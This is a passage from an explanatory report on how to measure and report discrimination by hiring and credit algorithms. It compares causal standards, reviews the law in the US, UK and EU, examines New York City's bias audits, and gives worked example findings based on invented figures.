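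Title VII creates a more specific problem for some causal corrections. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. Chiappa and Gillam's correction, which raises the marks of a group with worse schools, appears to do this. Xiang's method is easier to defend because the final model scores everyone by the same rule. But she also warns that courts suspicious of protected attributes in a model might be equally suspicious of them in its training data, a warning that applies to her own method.

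The law has become less favourable to corrections that use race since Xiang and Nachbar wrote in 2021. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended most race-conscious university admissions. *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) confirmed that a plaintiff from a majority group does not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII. An employer correcting a model would have a stronger case, though not a certain one, if it had evidence of the specific biased decisions behind the problem, had tested the replacement for the job, and had set no numerical target for each group.

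### A credit refusal in Finland

Sargeant and Magnusson use a Finnish case to illustrate how similar UK rules might apply. It was the first automated-decision case before Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, and it began with a clear but-for result. A bank refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system used sex, first language, age and place of residence, and gave women more points than men. He would have received the credit if he had been given a woman's points.

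The tribunal also considered whether the bank could justify its system. It accepted that a bank may assess creditworthiness, but required it to assess the individual, using information such as income and debts. The bank's system used neither the applicant's income nor his wider financial situation. The bank had no evidence that data about an area could show whether a particular resident would repay a loan. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine to enforce its order.

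In the UK, a lender that gave men fewer points would have even less room to justify it, because the law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination. In a 2009 case about admissions to a Jewish school, Lady Hale wrote that, however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". As an exception, the Equality Act lets an employer justify direct age discrimination. A but-for result about an explicit marker therefore proves more in the UK than in the United States, where a plaintiff may still have to prove intent.

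The same strictness limits how developers can correct bias. A model that gave extra points to a disadvantaged racial group would discriminate directly against everyone else, even if the points only offset earlier bias. Under certain conditions, the Equality Act does let an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified one.

Indirect discrimination can be justified if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and Magnusson propose separating real differences between people from differences that the model creates by mistake. For each person, they define:

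error = predicted probability − true probability

*Conditional estimation parity* requires a model's average error to be the same for every group once the auditor accounts for legitimate features. Suppose people in two groups have the same income and debts, but their true default rates are 8 and 6 percent. If a lender's model predicts 11 and 6 percent, two points of the five-point gap are a real difference, which the lender may be able to justify, and the other three are the model's error.

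This matches the legal question better than requiring equal predictions does, but it is hard to measure. Nobody observes a person's true probability of default, and a lender sees repayments only from people it accepted.

European data-protection law may help applicants get some of the evidence they need. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain intelligibly which personal data it used in an automated decision and how. The explanation could reveal that a lender used sex or postcode, but it would not let the applicant rerun the model. The EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems. Binkyte and colleagues point out that a rejected applicant may need the explanation to find out whether they qualify for it.

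### Matching test results to legal claims

The table covers employment claims under US law, except where it mentions the UK. In each case, the auditor also needs to show that the employer used the tested model and that its output affected the decision.

| Test result | Claim it can support | Evidence still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing an explicit group marker reverses one applicant's rejection, as for P | Disparate treatment under a but-for standard; direct discrimination in the UK | In the US, who knew about or chose the marker; in the UK, usually little more |
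| The marker adds points, but the applicant fails without it, as for R | Disparate treatment under Title VII's motivating-factor test; direct discrimination in the UK if the influence was more than trivial | In the US, that the marker counts as someone's motive; in both, what the applicant lost because of it |
| Changing names shifts the average decision in a paired test | A claim that disparate treatment was the employer's regular practice | Similar effects among real applicants, and evidence of intent |
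| A rejection reverses only when the postcode changes with the group, as for Q | Disparate treatment, if someone chose the postcode as a proxy | Why the employer or vendor used the postcode, and where Q would otherwise have lived |
| Removing a neutral rule closes the gap between groups | Disparate impact; indirect discrimination in the UK | Whether the employer can justify the rule, and whether a less harmful alternative exists |
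| Much of a gap passes through qualifications | An employer's defence to a disparate-impact claim | Proof that the job requires those qualifications, and that the model values them equally for each group |
| The gap is wider with the algorithm than under earlier human decisions | Disparate impact, with the algorithm as the challenged practice | Similar applicants in both periods, and the employer's justification |
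| No effect along the routes that the auditor forbade | A defence to a claim about those routes only | A legal basis for permitting the other routes, and a check for missing ones |

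## Choosing a standard and wording the finding

Suppose the invented hiring model, with its original 4-point marker, rejects 1,000 applicants from the protected group. Of these applicants, 300 have files that match P's, 200 match Q's, 100 match R's and 400 match S's. An auditor could correctly report that group membership affected 30, 50, 60 or 100 percent of these rejections, depending on the standard.

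| Standard | Applicants counted | Share | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for, postcode fixed | P | 30% | People the model would have accepted without the marker |
| But-for, postcode changes with the group | P, Q | 50% | People the model would have accepted if they had belonged to the other group and lived where they would then have lived |
| NESS | P, Q, R | 60% | People for whom the marker was needed to complete some set of problems sufficient for rejection |
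| Any contribution to the score | P, Q, R, S | 100% | People who received penalty points for group membership, even if the decision stayed the same |

A path-specific audit would find 30 percent if it forbade the marker's direct route but permitted the route through the postcode, and 50 percent if it forbade both.

These are all shares of *rejected* applicants. If 2,000 members of the group applied, the 300 people like P are 15 percent of the group's applicants, which a firm would probably prefer to publish. A report should always give the denominator for each percentage.

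The 50 percent figure is the least certain, because it assumes that all 200 people like Q would have had unflagged postcodes if they had belonged to the other group. If housing records suggested that only 60 percent of them would have, the figure would fall to 42 percent. The NESS figure depends on how the auditor divides the file. Splitting the licence penalty into two 6-point requirements would raise it to 100 percent. Merging R's failed test and missing licence into one "qualifications" field would lower it to 50 percent.

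### Moving the pass mark

The 30 percent figure requires no assumptions about anyone's life, but it depends on where the employer sets the threshold. It could change if the employer made the model more lenient, even with the same weights and the postcode still fixed in the test.

| Model rejects at | Applicants rejected | Rejected because of the marker | Share of rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
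| 10 points | 1,000 | 300 (P) | 30% |
| 12 points | 700 | 200 (Q) | 29% |
| 15 points | 500 | 400 (S) | 80% |
| 20 points | 100 | 100 (R) | 100% |

The marker adds 4 points to every file in every row, but it is decisive for different people at each threshold. An auditor who tested the model at a threshold of 10 points would not know that the marker could be decisive in 80 percent of rejections at 15.

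An employer could also reduce the but-for figure to zero without changing the marker. With the threshold back at 10, raising the penalty from 7 points to 10 would make a failed test enough for rejection on its own. The marker would then decide none of the 1,000 cases, and the NESS figure would also be zero. This would change actual decisions, since the model would also reject everyone in the other group who failed the test. But only the contribution to the score would show that the marker was still in the formula, where it could affect decisions again if the employer relaxed the test.

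### Six criteria for comparing the standards

The table compares the standards for an auditor choosing a default. "Legal fit" refers to claims of disparate treatment in US employment law.

| Criterion | But-for, postcode fixed | But-for, postcode changes | NESS | Any contribution | Path-specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal fit | Good for section 1981 and private age claims | Weak, unless someone chose the postcode as a proxy | No statute uses it | Good for Title VII, if the marker counts as a motive | Evidence about a cause, not a legal test |
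| Access and assumptions | Two runs per file | Two runs, plus evidence about applicants' lives | Many runs and an agreed list of factors | Scores or weights | Model, causal graph and labelled routes |
| Proxies | Misses any that stay fixed | Includes those the group affects | Includes only those listed as part of the attribute | Includes only those listed as part of the attribute | Includes those on forbidden routes |
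| Several sufficient reasons | Finds no cause | Finds no cause | Finds some causes, as for R | Counts every case | Usually finds no cause |
| How a firm could manipulate it | Move weight to a proxy | Dispute the evidence about applicants' lives | Split or merge fields | Move weight to a proxy | Label profitable routes as permitted |
| Clarity to applicants | High | Moderate | Low | High, but easy to mistake for a lost job | Depends on the number of routes |

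The access needed for NESS grows quickly with the number of factors when the auditor cannot read the formula. An applicant with 20 factors has 524,288 possible sets of factors that include the marker, and the auditor may have to test each set with and without the marker. Many of those sets would also produce unrealistic applications, such as one with no work history and no education.

But-for causation, with other facts held fixed, has the strongest case as the default standard for individual decisions. Barach's version needs only two queries per decision and no model of applicants' lives. It also identifies the right people better than a measure of how much the attribute contributed. Barach used census records to test whether group information's share of all the influences on each score could identify the decisions it had changed. The share did worse than chance, scoring 0.265 on a scale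 where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1, because it ignores how close the applicant was to the threshold. A serious weakness of the but-for test, which Barach acknowledges for this version, is that it misses any proxy the auditor does not list.

A test that lets the postcode change is the best default when a firm has already removed the obvious marker. If our employer deletes that marker, 700 people are still rejected and the other figures in the first table fall to zero, but this test still identifies the 200 people like Q, who make up 29 percent of the remaining rejections. A path-specific audit would also identify them if it treated the postcode route as forbidden. The argument for making path-specific tests the default is that the employer and the auditor must say whether the postcode is acceptable, whereas in a but-for test the auditor can treat it as acceptable without saying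 so, by holding it fixed.

The strongest case for NESS is applicants like R, whom the but-for tests miss, but it is hard to defend to S, who received the same penalty. Counting any contribution treats R and S alike and does not depend on the pass mark, but it groups P, who lost the job because of the marker, with people who would have been rejected anyway.

The best argument against relying on any one standard is that each can give a result of zero when another shows a problem. Reporting the contribution alongside a but-for result keeps a change in the pass mark from hiding the problem. Re-running the test with likely proxies changed helps detect a penalty that has been moved to one of them. An auditor with access to the model can easily measure the contribution and the but-for result, but the proxy test takes more work because it needs evidence about applicants.

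### Which standard suits which audit

In a lawsuit, the claim determines the standard. An expert should normally begin with the claimant's own file and the but-for test, because the result affects the remedy even under Title VII. For a Title VII claim, the expert should add the marker's contribution, which matters most to someone like R. The 1,000-applicant figures are useful mainly as evidence of a regular practice.

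A disparate-impact claim needs selection rates instead, and may require proof that a less discriminatory model was available. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* describes how claimants can show this without training a model as large as the defendant's. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, measures how accuracy trades off against the gap between groups, and extrapolates to a model of the defendant's size. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the model and its training set. The method worked in simulations, but a defendant could reasonably question whether it works on real applications.

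US credit claims now depend more on disparate treatment. According to Consumer Reports, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in April 2026, effective July 21, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. An auditor of a federal credit claim should therefore prioritise explicit markers and close proxies.

A regulator checking many employers should start by comparing groups' selection rates for each job, then run both but-for tests where the gaps are large. If the share of rejections affected rises from 30 to 50 percent when the test also changes postcodes, the employer should have to explain the postcode penalty. The regulator can demand the code and stored files, and should decide for itself which variables to hold fixed.

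A developer testing before release should look for any contribution from the attribute and its likely proxies, because nobody knows yet which thresholds customers will choose. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that employers commonly set different thresholds for the same kind of tool. The developer can also remove an unwanted penalty before anyone misses out on a job because of it. Testing several thresholds would show how serious the penalty could become.

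A public report should lead with the number of people whose decisions would have changed, since readers can understand that number without learning a theory of causation. The report should put the number who received a penalty next to it. NESS results belong in a technical appendix, if anywhere.

### What New York's bias audits measure

Audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 use none of these standards. They report selection rates and *impact ratios* (each group's rate divided by the highest group's) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. If the tool gives only scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

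The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers must publish a summary of the audit results but do not have to act on them. The department enforces the audit requirement and refers complaints of discrimination to another city agency. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure only disparate impact, and only for race and gender.

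An impact ratio can equal 1 even when a marker causes the model to reject hundreds of people. Suppose 2,000 people from each group apply to our employer. The model rejects the 1,000 members of the protected group described above. It also rejects 1,000 people from the other group, because more people in that group lack a licence. Both selection rates are 50 percent, so both impact ratios are 1. If the employer removed the marker, 300 more members of the protected group would pass, raising their rate to 65 percent. The other group's ratio would then fall to 0.77, below the four-fifths mark, so an employer judged only on ratios would have a reason to keep the marker.

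The difference also appears in real data. Kareem and Çeliktaş applied their path-specific measure to 1,000 German credit records, using a causal graph that assumed a direct route from sex to the decision. They estimated that sex changed 20.4 percent of decisions along this route, with an interval from 18.9 to 22.1 percent, while approval rates differed by only 8.7 percentage points. The estimate depends on their graph, but this pattern can easily arise when sex changes decisions in opposite directions, because those changes partly cancel in the approval rates.

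Published audits often measure even rates poorly. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them, covering July 2023 to November 2024. Just over half reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the city does not let auditors infer it. A few used invented test data, including randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

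To see how much the missing information could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

For example, if 50 of a group's 100 known members passed and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown, the group's pass rate could be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. If the highest group's pass rate is 50 percent, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.67. Among the published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70 percent could have been below 0.8. This bound is extreme because it assigns every unknown applicant to the group in question and assumes the tool rejected all of them. When the researchers spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as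 the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Combining data from different jobs can also hide gaps. New York lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4 million applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 to employers using pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Examined separately, nearly 11 percent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black candidates.

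This is strong evidence for auditing each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, although only about 40 percent of applicants had reported their race. They also calculate that 11,513 more applications from Black candidates would have succeeded at those positions if the tool had recommended them at the highest group's rate. That figure measures the size of the gap and does not mean that race caused 11,513 rejections.

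The same study shows that re-running a commercial tool is practical. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics evaluate a sample of applicants on 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. But an auditor could not use this access to run a simple but-for test of race, because the models scored gameplay and had no name or race field to change.

### Compliance, and the lack of a causal requirement

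In the law's early days, a Cornell University study found published audits for only 18 of 391 employers, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department.

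The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has a new commissioner, more money and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Better enforcement would produce more complete impact ratios, but it would not produce causal findings unless the city also changed what auditors must measure.

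No other US jurisdiction required bias audits of hiring tools when Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* appeared. California's rules treat testing, or the lack of it, as possible evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to audit without specifying which test to use. The Illinois amendments also require employers to give notice about AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Consumer Reports' own standard for financial products requires fairness testing based on outcomes even where federal law does not.

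The European Union may eventually provide more detailed rules. Its AI Act relies on technical standards for the details of many requirements, and European standards bodies are still developing the one on bias, prEN 18283 (CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the work). A draft dated November 2026 covers how to assess and treat bias from data and algorithm design, but the summary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, does not mention causal tests.

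Under the causal requirement Kareem and Çeliktaş propose for lenders, a lender would be non-compliant if a protected trait such as sex changed more than 5 percent of its decisions through forbidden causal routes. Such a limit could help a regulator decide which lenders to investigate first. It would be a mistake to use it as a test of legality, since a lender could turn down 50 of every 1,000 applicants because of their sex and still comply.

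### Reporting several results together

Publishing the 30, 50, 60 and 100 percent figures side by side shows readers how much the finding depends on the standard, but people could also misuse the figures. The employer could announce that 70 percent of rejections "had nothing to do with" group membership, even though every applicant received the 4-point penalty. A critic could announce that the model rejected all 1,000 people because of their group, when 700 of them would still have failed without the marker.

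Firms already overstate much simpler results. One vendor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", a causal claim that an audit of selection rates cannot support. An auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had declared that a tool failed.

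This risk justifies controlling how the results are presented, but not publishing only one of them. An auditor who published only the 30 percent figure would leave out the same information as a firm that quoted only that figure. The auditor should choose the main result before running the tests and state the most important qualification in the same sentence, for example: "The marker was decisive in 300 of 1,000 rejections and added penalty points in all 1,000." A firm could still quote half of that sentence, but anyone who found the original would see what the firm left out. The contract should require the firm to link to the full report whenever it cites a result.

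Readers also need to find the original audit. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address, and recommend that regulators keep a public archive. Kareem and Çeliktaş would go further and attach a digital fingerprint of the causal graph to the record of each decision, so that a firm could not secretly change its assumptions later. The fingerprint would prove which graph the firm chose and when, but not that the graph was right.

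Each applicant should learn how many points the marker added and whether the application would have passed without it, but does not need four percentages about other people.

### Three model findings

An auditor should state the causal result before calling it discrimination, and should use the word "discrimination" only when also giving the legal or other definition that applies. The findings below do not use the word.

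The first example uses the 1,000 rejected files and full access to the model. It would suit a lawsuit or a regulator's report.

> The auditor removed the group marker from the files of 1,000 rejected applicants, left their postcodes, test results and licences unchanged, and re-ran the version of the model that had rejected them. The model accepted 300 of the applicants, so under the but-for standard, the marker caused those 300 rejections. It also added 4 points to the other 700 applicants' scores without changing their decisions. The auditor tested every file, and repeated runs gave the same decisions, so the count has no sampling error. The test does not measure effects through postcodes or show who chose the marker or why.

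If the 1,000 files were a random sample from a much larger number of rejections, the auditor would instead report 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 27 to 33 percent.

A finding about a proxy needs more assumptions, and they should be as visible as the result. Here the housing estimate is invented.

The auditor removed the group marker and allowed postcodes to change with group membership, but kept test results and licences the same. Housing records suggest that 60 percent of the applicants at flagged postcodes (95 percent interval 50 to 70) would have had unflagged ones if they had belonged to the other group. Under a but-for standard that includes this change, group membership caused about 420 of the 1,000 rejections (400 to 440), assuming that no applicant would have moved to a flagged postcode. The estimate does not identify which applicants at flagged postcodes would have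 passed, or show whether the employer can justify using postcodes.

An auditor who can only query a language model usually has to change a signal such as a name. These figures are also invented.

> The auditor submitted 2,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, with the same model version, instructions and job advertisement within each pair. In 130 pairs, only the white-named candidate advanced, and in 70, only the Black-named candidate did. Under a but-for standard applied to the average decision, changing the name from white to Black lowered the advancement rate by 3.0 percentage points (95 percent interval: 1.6 to 4.4). Decisions differed in 10 percent of pairs, but also in 8 percent of control pairs with two names from the same group, so the test does not show which individual decisions changed because of the name. It also does not measure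 the effect of other signals of race, or the effect on the employer's real applicants.

If the interval in that last finding ran from −0.5 to 0.9 points instead, the auditor should write that the test found no clear difference between the names and that an average penalty above 0.9 points is unlikely for CVs like these. The auditor should not write that the model is unbiased, because the test could not show that.
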